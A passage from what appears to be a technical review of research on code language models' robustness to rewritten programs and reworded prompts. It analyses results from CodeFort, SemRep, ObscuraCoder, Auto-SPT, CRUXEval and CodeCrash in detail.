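| Renaming to `VAR_0` | 49.3 | 49.1 | 48.1 |
| Renaming to a random string | 37.1 | 37.1 | 36.0 |
| All seven together | 2.6 | 27.7 | 27.7 |

Almost the whole gain comes from dead-code insertion. Results for the other five rewrites changed by little more than a point in either direction, and renaming to a random string became slightly more harmful. The 2-billion-parameter model shows the same pattern. Its robust pass rate rose from 3.9 to 32.9 per cent under dead-code insertion but fell from 31.7 to 30.6 per cent under random renaming.

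The worst-case score for the whole class does not show this. Dead code had kept the score low, and training largely removed that weakness, so the score could rise tenfold without any progress on the other rewrites. Random renaming now limits it to at most 36.0 per cent. Without dead code in the class, the score could have been at most 37.1 per cent before robust training and 36.0 per cent after it, and CodeFort would probably have appeared to bring no improvement on code rewrites.

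Dead code may be easier to train against than renamed variables because it leaves the original program intact, and the model can learn to skip the added lines. Renaming `total` to a random string removes a clue to the variable's purpose, which the model then has to infer from the rest of the code.

Part of the gain may also come from a flaw in the test. One of the paper's examples asks for a function that checks whether all the numbers in a list are different. The prompt's code ends like this, with the last two lines inserted as dead code:

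```python
    if len(data) == len(set(data)):
        if False:
            return True
```

After ordinary fine-tuning, the largest model wrote only `return False`, so the function could never return `True`. After robust training, it wrote `return True` and then `return False`, which is correct. But the inserted `return True` is also the line the function needs next. The only other line of code in the prompt is the `if` above it, so the statement apparently came from the hidden half of the solution. The same seems true of the `return ret` that misled CodeGen in *ReCode*'s example.

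If the dead code often contains a line of the answer, a model can learn to use it as a hint. This would explain an odd result in the table. The trained model solved 55.2 per cent of the problems in all ten versions with dead code in the last position, but only 53.2 per cent without dead code. Scores were higher with dead code at all three model sizes, with random augmentation as well as with the full method. A fairer test would use dead code from an unrelated program.

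Outside code rewrites, the largest model improved most on blank lines, where its robust pass rate rose from 39.7 to 48.6 per cent, while the model with 2 billion parameters gained only 2.4 points. Some of the largest model's gain may be specific to it, because in *ReCode* it was unusually weak on blank lines and the smaller and larger versions were not. Its robust pass rate with synonyms in the docstring rose from 22.1 to 25.1 per cent. Robustness to function-name edits as a class barely improved, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the small number of such edits in the training data.

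### What each technique adds

Zhang and colleagues trained many variants of the 350-million-parameter model to compare the techniques. In the first experiment, they varied how they treated context-free perturbations and used random augmentation for context-sensitive ones.

| Training | Robust pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 7.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with ContraSeq | 7.8 |
| Random augmentation | 10.6 |
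| Random augmentation with masked loss | 11.1 |
| The same with 20 per cent perturbed | 10.5 |
| Masked batch augmentation | 11.0 |
| Masked batch augmentation with logit pairing | 11.5 |
| The same with ContraToken | 11.2 |
| The same with ContraSeq instead | 11.5 |

Masking, batch augmentation and logit pairing each appear to add about half a point, if batch augmentation is compared with masked training that uses the same share of perturbed data. Half a point is five or six of the 1,138 problems, and each variant has only one result, so any one of these gains could be due to chance.

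The second experiment varied the treatment of context-sensitive perturbations, and the differences were even smaller. Name dropout raised the robust pass rate from 10.8 to 10.9 per cent, and ContraName had about the same effect. Using both was no better than using either alone, and adding ContraToken lowered the rate to 10.4 per cent. The combined method reached 12.5 per cent, and its gain over random augmentation is less likely to be due to chance than these small differences.

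ContraSeq, the closest equivalent of the loss that had worked so well for encoders, gave the clearest negative result. Used alone, it raised the average robust pass rate only from 7.5 to 7.8 per cent, and the rate under code rewrites fell slightly, from 1.5 to 1.4 per cent. Random augmentation raised the rate under code rewrites to 8.6 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues think that comparing whole programs is too coarse for a model that predicts one token at a time. Later steps use an encoder's summary of a program, so making that summary stable directly stabilises the result. A generator, however, never uses the average of its representations to write code. That average can be nearly the same for two versions of a program even if the model predicts the wrong token after the dead code in one of them. Random augmentation trains the model's token predictions directly.

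ContraSeq also compares each program with fewer unrelated ones. ContraCode kept over 100,000 unrelated programs in a queue, and ContraBERT kept 65,536. ContraSeq uses only the current batch, which provides at most 1,022 when it contains 512 programs and their copies. If a program has a similarity of 0.9 with its partner and 0.5 with everything else, the loss at CodeFort's setting of τ = 0.05 is about 3.1 with 65,536 unrelated programs, 0.29 with 1,022 and 0.005 with 14. With a small batch, the task soon becomes too easy to teach the model much. A queue might therefore improve ContraSeq, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test one, and they tried the contrastive losses only on their smallest model.

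### Unfamiliar rewrites and searched attacks

CodeFort's training and test perturbations both come from *ReCode*. The programs differ, but the procedures that alter them are the same, so a model may learn to recognise the particular forms that *ReCode* produces. A model that has learned to skip everything under `if False:`, for example, might still stumble over this block in `count_below`, which never runs either:

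```python
        if len(nums) < 0:
            return total
```

When Liu, Wu and colleagues left variable renaming out of ContraBERT's training but kept the other eight perturbations, accuracy after eight renamings fell from 65 to 29 per cent. Even training on dead code, reordered statements and new function names gave the encoder little protection against new variable names. Zhang and colleagues expect their CodeFort models to generalise to other benchmarks because The Stack consists of real programs, but they didn't leave out any kind of rewrite to test this.

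They also didn't run a searched attack on the trained models, and the history of logit pairing shows why one is needed. Kannan and colleagues reported that logit pairing raised an image classifier's accuracy under attack on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, from 3.9 to 27.9 per cent. Their attacks took at most ten steps. Four months later, in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) reduced the released model's accuracy to 0.6 per cent with attacks of up to 1,000 steps. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said their own figures came from different, unreleased models.

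Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained their own classifiers and found a less extreme result. Under their strongest attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, a model with adversarial logit pairing kept 10.7 per cent accuracy, and the best model with adversarial training alone kept 7.3. Variants that took less computation because they needed no attacked images during training did much worse. On handwritten digits, the accuracy of one variant fell from 70.6 to 5.0 per cent when the attack used more and larger steps and 10,000 random starting points. These variants had made the loss so uneven that an attack following its gradient got stuck, even though changes to the images that would fool the model still existed.

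CodeFort's scores can't be inflated in this way, because *ReCode* chooses its rewrites at random, not by following a gradient. But the trained models score low on random names, which suggests that a search for the most harmful names would find many more failures.

CodeFort's trained models all belong to one family from 2022, and newer models may have less to gain. Llama-3, from 2024, withstood dead code better than older models, without robust training. The most similar later studies, *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) and *SemRep*, use different training data and tasks, so they don't show whether CodeFort's gains would carry over to a newer generator.

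## Two training studies of 2026: perturbed instructions and rewriting as a task

CodeFort trained models from 2022 on randomly perturbed programs, and most of its gain came from that simple augmentation. Two studies from 2026 train newer models in other ways. The first fine-tunes models on perturbed instructions, and the second teaches a model to write equivalent versions of a program before it edits one.

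### Nine ways to alter an instruction

In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, published in February 2026, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues fine-tuned five base models: CodeGen-multi with 2 billion parameters (2022), StarCoderBase with 1 and 3 billion (2023), CodeLlama with 7 billion (2023) and DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion (2024). They count six because they trained CodeLlama at two levels of numerical precision.

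The training data consists of 30,087 programming instructions, each paired with an answer, so the training is a form of instruction tuning. Liu and colleagues altered the instructions with nine edits at three levels. Here is how each edit might change the description of `count_below`.

| Level | Edit | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| (Original) | None | Return how many numbers in nums are smaller than limit. |
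| Character | Typos | Retirn how many numbers in nums are smaller thsn limit. |
| Character | Swapped letters | Retrun how many nubmers in nums are smaller than limit. |
| Character | Random capitals | RetUrn how maNy numbers in nums are smAller than limit. |
| Word | Inserted synonyms | Return how many numbers figures in nums are smaller than limit. |
| Word | Substituted synonyms | Return how many figures in nums are smaller than limit. |
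| Word | Changed inflections | Returns how many number in nums are smaller than limit. |
| Sentence | Translation there and back | Indicate how many numbers in nums lie below limit. |
| Sentence | Past tense | Returned how many numbers in nums were smaller than limit. |
| Sentence | Future tense | Will return how many numbers in nums will be smaller than limit. |

All nine edits change only natural language. Liu and colleagues write that the structure of their training data allowed no other kind, and that they didn't explore the effect of changing variable or function names. Their results are therefore not direct evidence about renaming, dead code or any other semantics-preserving rewrite of code.

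They made 13 fully perturbed datasets: one for each of the nine edits, one for each of the three levels, and one that mixes all nine edits. Another 15 combine perturbed and unperturbed instructions in five ratios, with three random draws of each, and four more vary the amount of data. Together with the unperturbed data, that makes 33 datasets. Fine-tuning six base configurations on each dataset produced 198 models.

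### What the perturbations add to fine-tuning

The next table gives pass@1 on HumanEval for three versions of each model: the base model, the one fine-tuned on clean instructions and the one fine-tuned on all nine edits. The perturbed prompts also mix all nine edits. The last column gives the relative degradation, which is the drop in pass@1 divided by pass@1 on unchanged prompts.

| Model | Unchanged prompts: base / clean / perturbed (%) | Perturbed prompts: base / clean / perturbed (%) | Degradation: base / clean / perturbed (%) |
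|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-1B | 15.3 / 21.3 / 20.2 | 3.0 / 17.9 / 17.7 | 80.4 / 16.0 / 12.4 |
| StarCoderBase-3B | 20.2 / 25.3 / 24.3 | 3.1 / 23.6 / 23.8 | 84.7 / 6.7 / 2.1 |
| CodeGen-2B | 14.3 / 13.8 / 14.2 | 4.7 / 14.3 / 14.7 | 67.1 / −3.6 / −3.5 |
| CodeLlama-7B, 32-bit | 28.7 / 35.4 / 33.0 | 3.2 / 25.4 / 29.3 | 88.9 / 28.3 / 11.2 |
| CodeLlama-7B, 16-bit | 28.6 / 37.9 / 37.5 | 3.1 / 31.3 / 33.0 | 89.2 / 17.4 / 12.0 |
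| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 49.4 / 51.5 / 50.0 | 20.2 / 45.2 / 42.4 | 59.1 / 12.2 / 15.2 |
| Average | 26.1 / 30.9 / 29.9 | 6.2 / 26.3 / 26.8 | 78.2 / 12.8 / 8.2 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on perturbed data usually reduces the degradation by 4 to 6 per cent compared with clean fine-tuning, but lowers pass@1 by 1 to 3 per cent. These figures roughly match the table if both are read as percentage points. They also find that the least robust models gain most. CodeLlama at 32-bit precision, which lost the largest share after clean fine-tuning, improved by 17 points, while DeepSeek-Coder, the most robust base model, got 3 points worse.

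Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on clean data. This raised the average pass rate on perturbed prompts from 6.2 to 26.3 per cent, and perturbed data added half a point, which is less than one of the 161 problems in the test. Degradation fell by more than that gain suggests because it measures the relative drop in pass rate from unchanged to perturbed prompts, so a model can lower it by solving fewer unchanged problems. For example, training StarCoderBase-1B on perturbed instead of clean instructions lowered its pass rate from 17.9 to 17.7 per cent on perturbed prompts and from 21.3 to 20.2 per cent on unchanged ones. Its degradation therefore improved from 16.0 to 12.4 per cent, although it solved fewer problems of both kinds. Only CodeLlama clearly solved more perturbed problems after training on perturbed instructions than after training on clean ones.

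The statistical tests are inconclusive. The most impressive one showed an improvement in all 120 pairs of models, but it compares fine-tuned models with base models, so it mostly measures the benefit of fine-tuning itself. Compared with clean fine-tuning, character, word and mixed training significantly reduced the degradation, while sentence training didn't (p = 0.46). Each comparison has 24 pairs, but they aren't independent because they come from the same six configurations. On the mixed test prompts alone, which leaves six pairs, no kind of training had a significant effect. One published p-value, 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 24 pairs, must be a misprint, because this test can't produce a value below about 10⁻⁷ with that many pairs.

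Liu and colleagues also report how training StarCoderBase-1B at one level affects its results at the others, which tests the model on kinds of edit it hasn't seen in training.

| Test prompts | Clean training (%) | Character training (%) | Word training (%) | Sentence training (%) | Mixed training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 21.3 | 17.9 | 17.1 | 20.7 | 20.2 |
| Character edits | 14.3 | 15.6 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
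| Word edits | 18.4 | 15.2 | 16.5 | 17.6 | 18.5 |
| Sentence edits | 18.9 | 16.6 | 16.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 |

When a model was trained on one level of edit and tested on another, it solved fewer problems than the model trained on clean data in four of the six combinations, and led by less than a percentage point in the other two. The degradation score again makes the results look better. On sentence edits, the model trained on word edits has a degradation of only 1.8 per cent, against 11.3 per cent for the model trained on clean data, but it solves fewer problems (16.8 per cent against 18.9). Mixed training did best on character edits and was ahead of clean training at all three levels, though only slightly for words and sentences. On prompts that mix all the edits, it was slightly behind (17.7 per cent against 17.9). These results, from one small model, only weakly support Liu and colleagues'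 advice to mix the levels.

### Base models that lose 80 per cent

The degradation is calculated from ordinary pass@1 on the perturbed prompts, so a strict scoring rule can't explain the high values for the base models. For StarCoderBase-1B, pass@1 fell from 15.3 to 3.0, a relative drop of 80.4 per cent. *ReCode*'s robust drop is a stricter measure, so the two aren't comparable, and the degradation would normally be lower on the same outputs. In *ReCode*, CodeGen-multi with 2 billion parameters had an average robust drop of 62 per cent. The model of the same name lost 67 per cent under the milder score, with edits to the description only.

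Rewording alone seems unlikely to explain such low scores. StarCoderBase-1B solved 2.3 per cent of the problems after character edits, 2.9 after word edits and 3.4 after sentence edits. A change of tense should do much less harm than scattered typos, so nearly equal losses suggest a common cause, such as a fault in how the altered descriptions were put back into the prompts. The same group's 2025 tests had a similar pattern on MBPP, where six unrelated attacks all left Llama-3 with about the same pass rate. Fine-tuning on complete instructions might teach a model to tolerate such a fault, which would explain why clean data helped so much. This is a guess, but it affects the earlier question of whether instruction tuning protects against reworded descriptions. The clean fine-tuning results allow a comparison between a base model and its own instruction-tuned version, which the other evidence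 lacks. The fall in degradation from 78 to 13 per cent would be strong evidence of protection if the base models' scores were reliable.

### How much perturbed data to use

Liu and colleagues next varied the share of perturbed instructions from 0 to 100 per cent. They recommend 50 to 70 per cent, about two to three times the share that CodeFort used. In that range, pass@1 on unchanged prompts fell by less than 5 per cent, and the degradation fell by up to 19.6, for CodeLlama with 70 per cent perturbed data. The paper gives this figure once as a relative reduction and once in percentage points. Percentage points fit better, because CodeLlama's degradation was 17 points lower when all its data was perturbed.

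Shares of perturbed data below 30 per cent had little effect. According to the results, the models became even more robust at 90 per cent and above but lost accuracy. The discussion, however, places the highest robustness between 50 and 70 per cent. The curves are not smooth and differ between models; CodeGen, for example, hardly changed beyond 50 per cent. A developer could conclude that a moderate share does little damage, but the evidence for an optimal share is weak.

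The third experiment kept the share at 60 per cent and varied the dataset from a quarter to three times its original size.

- **A quarter or a half:** pass@1 on unchanged prompts fell by 15 to 25 per cent on average, and the degradation rose by 20 to 40 per cent.
- **Double:** the degradation fell by 25 to 35 per cent on average in four of the six configurations, with little change on unchanged prompts.
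- **Triple:** only CodeGen improved further. Some of the others became slightly worse.

The gains from doubling the data are relative. StarCoderBase-1B's degradation fell by 27.4 per cent, which is about 3 points if it started near the 12 per cent in the table above, or roughly one more problem solved out of 161. Doubling the data also doubled the training, since the models went through each dataset the same number of times, and there was no unperturbed dataset of double size for comparison. Ordinary fine-tuning brought most of the benefit in the first experiment, so longer training may explain part of the gain here too. Liu and colleagues attribute the lack of further gains at triple size to redundant examples.

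They tested only Python in detail, and early trials in Java and C++ gave notably worse results. They also warn that models with more than 8 billion parameters may behave differently.

### Writing an equivalent program first

*SemRep*, from March 2026, deals with code itself. Li, Song and colleagues worked on code editing, where a model receives a program and an instruction such as "run these in parallel" and must make the change without breaking anything else. Their main model, QwQ-32B, is a 2025 reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, much newer and larger than the generators in the other training studies.

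The training uses reinforcement learning and has two stages. In the first, the model receives a program and has to write a different one that does the same. The reward is

R₁ = 1.3 · [it compiles] + 0.5 · [it gives the same outputs on all tests]

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For `count_below`, the single line `return sum(x < limit for x in nums)` would earn 1.8. With `<=` in place of `<`, it would earn only 1.3, provided that one of the tests includes a number equal to the limit. If no test does, the wrong program gets the full reward, a weakness that Li, Song and colleagues acknowledge. An exact copy of the input doesn't count, but a version with new variable names does.

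The method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If two of four answers receive 1.8 and the other two receive 1.3, the average is 1.55, and training makes the first two more likely.

The second stage trains the editing itself, with the reward

R₂ = 1.0 · [it compiles] + 0.3 · [old behaviour is preserved] + 0.1 · [the requested change works]

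Neither reward compares the model's answers on two versions of the same program. SemRep learns to produce equivalent programs, and any agreement between its answers on those programs is a side effect of that training.

When the trained model edits a program, it first writes equivalent versions. The best one is chosen using tests, and the model then applies the instruction to it. In one example, a function queries several language models one after another and returns their answers in order. A model that tried to speed this up directly used a Python function that returns each answer as soon as it arrives, so the answers no longer matched the models that gave them. SemRep first moved the code for a single query into a helper function, without speeding anything up. It then ran the helper for all the models at once and kept the answers in order.

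Li, Song and colleagues compared SemRep with the same base model trained only on editing. Half of SemRep's training steps went to the first stage, but both versions had the same total number of steps, so longer training can't explain any difference between them.

### The 6.7 per cent gain in consistency

The robustness test applied *ReCode*'s three main kinds of perturbation (to docstrings, code and layout) to EditBench, a set of editing tasks from real projects. The published percentages fit a set of 108 tasks. Consistency is the share of tasks where every test has the same outcome before and after the perturbation. It is close to 100% minus Robust Relative, because improvements also count as changes.

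| Model | Unchanged (%) | Perturbed (%) | Relative fall (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 50.9 | 47.2 | 7.3 | 76.9 |
| QwQ-32B, trained only on editing | 53.7 | 50.9 | 5.2 | 75.0 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025) | 57.4 | 53.7 | 6.5 | 83.3 |
| SemRep | 57.4 | 53.7 | 6.5 | 88.9 |

The abstract of *SemRep* reports 6.7 per cent better robustness than the fine-tuned baseline. That figure matches the comparison with o4-mini, since SemRep's 88.9 is 6.7 per cent more than o4-mini's 83.3. SemRep's lead over the model trained only on editing is larger, at nearly 14 percentage points. Perturbation changed the test outcomes on 12 tasks for SemRep and on 27 for that model, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance in the choice of tasks.

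SemRep's answers changed less often, but its overall success was no better preserved. It lost 6.5 per cent of its pass rate and the editing-only model lost 5.2 per cent, a difference of one task (four lost against three). Consistency matters more to a user who wants the same result whatever names the code uses, while someone who counts working edits benefits from SemRep because it solves more tasks to begin with.

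Sampling may also account for some of the changes. The models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7, so two runs on the same unchanged prompt would also differ on some tasks. SemRep may simply vary less from run to run. Without results from repeated runs on unchanged prompts, there is no way to tell how many of the 27 and 12 changes the perturbations caused.

It is also unclear which part of SemRep helps. Li, Song and colleagues suggest that the first step may turn perturbed code back into a familiar form, or that training may have taught the model to recognise equivalent versions. They tested the parts separately only on unchanged prompts. Adding the two-step procedure to the editing-only model raised its pass rate on these from 53.7 to 56.5 per cent, while adding only the new training stage raised it to 55.6. A developer might therefore get part of the benefit without the extra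 training.

SemRep's training didn't use the *ReCode* procedures that produced the test rewrites, but the kinds of rewrite probably overlapped, since the prompts for the first stage suggest renaming variables and restructuring code. The robustness results aren't broken down by rewrite, so it's unclear whether SemRep copes with dead code, for example, or gains only on docstrings.

### Learning from obfuscated code

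Equivalent programs can also enter a model's training much earlier. Paul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ObscuraCoder*, trained generators from scratch on obfuscated code, in which a program replaces meaningful names with numbered placeholders. `count_below` might become:

```python
def FUNC_0(VAR_0, limit):
    VAR_1 = 0
    for VAR_2 in range(len(VAR_0)):
        if VAR_0[VAR_2] < limit:
            VAR_1 += 1
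    return VAR_1
```

The share of replaced names varies at random up to 90 per cent, so some clues remain. Paul and colleagues made about 55 million pairs of original and obfuscated files in seven languages and trained the models to translate in both directions. In about a quarter of the files, they also disguised the names of imported libraries, which breaks the program but teaches the models how libraries are used.

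They trained models of four sizes, from 255 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and an ordinary model of each size for comparison, each on 272 billion tokens. The ordinary models' training data had more plain source code in place of the obfuscated files and pairs. The table gives the results at the largest size. The first three rows are pass rates on HumanEval with *ReCode*'s perturbations, and the last is an average over five languages with unchanged prompts.

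| Test | Ordinary training (%) | ObscuraCoder (%) | Relative gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout edits | 34.7 | 45.3 | 31 |
| Code rewrites | 26.2 | 36.0 | 37 |
| Function-name edits | 14.7 | 20.1 | 37 |
| Unchanged prompts, five languages | 16.7 | 23.6 | 41 |

Paul and colleagues take the large gains on *ReCode* as evidence that the model better understands what code means. But it improved at least as much on unchanged prompts, and the same was true at 1.2 billion parameters. A model that had become better at programming but no more robust could produce these figures. This comparison is rough because the problem sets differ, but the *ReCode* scores are given without a nominal pass rate, so a robust drop can't be calculated.

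Some of the test perturbations were new to ObscuraCoder, since its training changed names and imports but not layout, loops or dead code. However, *ReCode* also renames variables to `VAR_0`, a placeholder that the obfuscated files use and that has a special token in ObscuraCoder's vocabulary. The combined score for code rewrites doesn't separate this familiar renaming from the other perturbations.

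The timing of the training mattered. When Paul and colleagues continued training the ordinary 2.8-billion-parameter model on 8 billion tokens of pairs, its score under code rewrites rose only from 26.2 to 26.9 per cent, and the smallest model's score fell. Developers can't expect much from adding a little obfuscated code after a model has been trained. Training on more ordinary code can also help more than obfuscation. StarCoder2, which has 3 billion parameters and was trained on about twelve times as many tokens, scored 47.7 per cent.

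### Rewrites that a language model designs

All of these methods raise the question of how far training on some rewrites protects against others. *Auto-SPT* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2025) tested this most directly, although its models detect duplicate code rather than write code.

They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to invent semantics-preserving rewrites, each different from those already on its list, and then to write programs that apply them. For each rewrite, they generated 20 such programs and kept the one that scored best on 1,000 test programs. A rewritten test program counted only if it still passed its unit tests, and it scored higher the less similar a duplicate detector rated it to the original. The 20 new rewrites are elaborate. For instance, one stores variables in the bits of a single number, and another spreads a calculation over a chain of generators. The most widely applicable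 rewrite worked on 840 of the 1,000 test programs, and the least widely applicable worked on 11.

A search then combined the rewrites to mislead each detector as much as possible. The detectors give a distance of 0 to programs they rate as equivalent and 1 to unrelated ones. With *ReCode*'s versions of four familiar rewrites, such as renaming and loop switches, the search raised CodeBERT's average distance to 0.24. The average reached 0.51 with Gemini's own versions of the same four, and 0.95 with the 20 new rewrites. EmbeddingGemma, an encoder from 2025, went from 0.29 to 0.80, so the weakness isn't confined to old models.

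Hooda and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT on data in which half the programs had been rewritten in one of the four familiar ways. Training on *ReCode*'s versions protected well against those versions but helped only slightly against Gemini's versions of the same four rewrites. Training on Gemini's versions protected against both. Neither kind of training helped more than slightly against the 20 new rewrites. They didn't train a detector on the new rewrites, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on a greater variety of rewrites would solve the problem.

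*Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026) reports a better outcome for four other encoders. Training them on equivalent programs made them more robust at comparing and classifying code, with no loss of ordinary performance. But that training also relied on chosen kinds of rewrite, and Hooda and colleagues' results suggest that even implementing the same kind of rewrite differently can undo much of the protection. CodeFort's large gain on dead code may also shrink under a different implementation, since its training and test rewrites came from the same tool.

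## Reasoning models predicting what rewritten programs do

In output prediction, a model receives a complete function and one input, such as `count_below([3, 8, 1], 5)`, and has to state the result, here 2. It writes no code, so a high score doesn't show that it would continue a rewritten program correctly. Researchers have used this task to test the effect of rewrites on much stronger models than the code generators in most of the training studies. As far as is publicly known, the developers of these stronger models didn't train them specifically to withstand rewrites, so the results indicate how much robustness comes from ordinary training and from reasoning, the intermediate text that some models produce before they answer.

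### GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on CRUXEval

CRUXEval, a benchmark from 2024, consists of 800 short Python functions written by Code Llama, each with an input and the correct output. Every function has the name `f`, so the name gives no clue to its purpose. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, altered these programs in two ways and ran the altered versions to check that the output stayed the same. One set contains operand swaps, loop switches, dead code and `if` statements with their two branches exchanged. The other contains renamed programs. The new names come from 50 large Python projects, and names that occur often there are more likely to be drawn. A renamed `count_below` might look like this:

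```python
def f(name, path):
    value = 0
    for args in range(len(name)):
        if name[args] < path:
            value += 1
    return value
```

Such names are common in the training data of any code model, but here they are irrelevant or misleading. The table shows how often eight of the 14 models predicted the right output.

| Model | Original (%) | Rewritten (%) | Renamed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
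| GPT-5.2 | 99.2 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 95.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2 | 87.9 | 93.9 |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.6 | 57.9 | 66.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 66.1 | 61.7 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.9 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 62.6 | 60.3 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 37.0 | 35.5 | 34.4 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both date from late 2025 and had the same score on the original programs. GPT-5.2 lost about 23 percentage points under either rewriting or renaming, while Gemini lost 3.4 points under rewriting and 0.9 under renaming. The 0.9-point loss isn't statistically significant. The 11 open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, lost an average of 3 points under each kind of change. Two of them, the Nemotron models, lost 10 to 11 points under rewriting, although their developers had trained them to reason about code.

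DeepSeek's distilled models allow a cleaner test of reasoning because each can be compared with a counterpart that had no reasoning training. DeepSeek made them by training existing models on reasoning text from its large R1 model. The 8B model comes from Llama 3.1 8B and the 7B model from Qwen2.5 Math 7B. Reasoning training raised accuracy by 26 to 28 points in the three pairs but changed robustness much less. In five of six comparisons, the distilled model lost a smaller share of its score than its counterpart, usually by a narrow margin.

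### Why GPT-5.2 lost 23 points

Spiess and colleagues also tested 684 unchanged programs on ten new inputs each, made by changes such as adding or altering a list element. In a further test on the same programs, with either the original or changed inputs, they reworded the prompt to tell the model to track types and to name the error if the program crashes.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 (%) | GPT-5 Nano (%) | Gemini 3 Pro (%) |
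|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1 | 96.8 | 99.1 |
| Inputs | 79.6 | 96.6 | 99.4 |
| Prompt | 76.2 | 97.1 | 99.4 |
| Inputs and prompt | 76.0 | 96.9 | 99.3 |

GPT-5.2 reached 99 per cent accuracy only when the program, the input and the prompt all matched the published benchmark. Changing any of them lowered accuracy to between 76 and 80 per cent. Rewording the prompt lowered accuracy as much as rewriting the program, so the 23-point loss may have little to do with rewrites.

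One possible cause is that the model memorised the answers. OpenAI's description of the model, *GPT-5.2*, gives its knowledge cutoff as 31 August 2025, long after CRUXEval appeared. A model that had memorised the published answers would do worse on new inputs, which have no published answers. But those memorised answers would still be correct if only the prompt were reworded, and with the reworded prompt GPT-5.2 did no better on the published inputs than on new ones. Memorisation could explain this result only if the model recalls answers solely when given the benchmark's exact wording.

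The run settings are another possible explanation. Spiess and colleagues used each company's defaults because developers often leave them unchanged. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* lists the model's default reasoning effort as "none" and advises users who keep that setting to encourage the model to think or outline its steps. CRUXEval's prompt instead forbids any extra information. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* lists the default for Gemini 3 Pro as "high". The study therefore probably compared GPT-5.2 answering at once with Gemini 3 Pro reasoning at length.

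A score of 76 to 80 per cent is plausible for a strong model that answers without reasoning first. In another study, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored about 71 per cent on CRUXEval this way, while several reasoning models scored between 93 and 98. GPT-5.2's 99 per cent needs explaining. My guess is that the runs on the unchanged benchmark may have used reasoning and the later ones didn't, though Spiess and colleagues mention no such difference. Running GPT-5.2 on the original and altered programs at two fixed levels of reasoning would show whether this is the explanation.

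Spiess and colleagues suggest that the smaller GPT-5 Nano held up better because it may be a compressed version of GPT-5, and storing weights at lower precision may reduce overfitting. They name model configuration as a possible influence on their results but don't discuss the different reasoning defaults. They also report that GPT-5.2 fell from 81 to 76 per cent with the new prompt, but this is the average over original and new inputs. On the original inputs alone, the fall was larger, from 99 to 76 per cent.

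The wording of the prompt had an even larger effect on inputs that make a program crash. GPT-5.2 named the right error in only 15 per cent of these cases with the original prompt, which doesn't mention errors, and in 81 per cent when the prompt asked for them. Gemini went from 49 to 98 per cent.

GPT-5 Nano's results are clearer evidence about rewrites than GPT-5.2's. New inputs and a new prompt hardly affected its accuracy, but rewriting the programs lowered it by 9.3 points and renaming lowered it by 3.3. Neither memorisation nor the prompt can easily explain those drops. Memorisation can't explain Gemini's high accuracy either, since Gemini gave the right output for the original input and all ten new ones on 97 per cent of the programs.

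### Answering at once or working step by step

*CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same models with and without intermediate steps. The test adds 479 questions from LiveCodeBench, based on 85 programs that people submitted to the programming site LeetCode. It covers 17 models from 2024 and, separately, several reasoning models from early 2025.

Lam and colleagues used three plain rewrites. They replaced names with placeholders such as `Var_1`, turned conditions into longer equivalents, and added code with no effect, such as branches that never run and functions that nothing calls. When the 17 models answered immediately, renaming lowered scores by an average of 4.6 points, the longer conditions by 1.6 and the added code by 6.5. All three together lowered scores by 14.0 points. Renaming lowered scores more on LiveCodeBench (8.2 points) than on CRUXEval (2.4), because LiveCodeBench's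 functions have meaningful names.

Larger models mostly lost a smaller share of their score when Lam and colleagues combined the three rewrites. Llama 3.1 lost 22 per cent at 8 billion parameters and 19 per cent at both 70 and 405 billion, although in percentage points the largest model lost more than the smallest (about 11 against 8). Qwen2.5 lost 35 per cent at 7 billion, 36 at 14 billion, 25 at 32 billion and 24 at 72 billion. Google's Gemini 1.5 was an exception, with the larger Pro version losing 21 per cent and Flash 16. The pattern was less favourable in code generation, where CodeGen's robust drop under *ReCode*'s perturbations was about the same at 2 and 16 billion parameters.

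Working step by step usually helped more than size did. When Lam and colleagues asked each model to write out its steps and allowed it 2,000 tokens instead of 200, the average loss under the combined rewrites fell from 25 to 15 per cent. GPT-4o's loss fell from 20 to 5 per cent, but that of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 22 to 28 per cent. A small model may make more mistakes in the extra steps that a longer program requires.

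Models trained to reason lost very little under the same rewrites. The largest loss for o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B on either benchmark was 1.8 points. DeepSeek developed R1 and the ordinary model V3 from the same base model, which makes them useful to compare. V3 lost 21 per cent when it answered immediately and 10 per cent when it worked step by step, while R1 lost about 1 per cent.

The reasoning models remained stable but used 50 to 140 per cent more tokens on the rewritten programs, partly because these programs were longer. A strict limit on reasoning might therefore make the models less robust. They also scored between 93 and 100 per cent on the unchanged programs, so the tasks were easy for them, and rewriting harder programs might lower their scores more.

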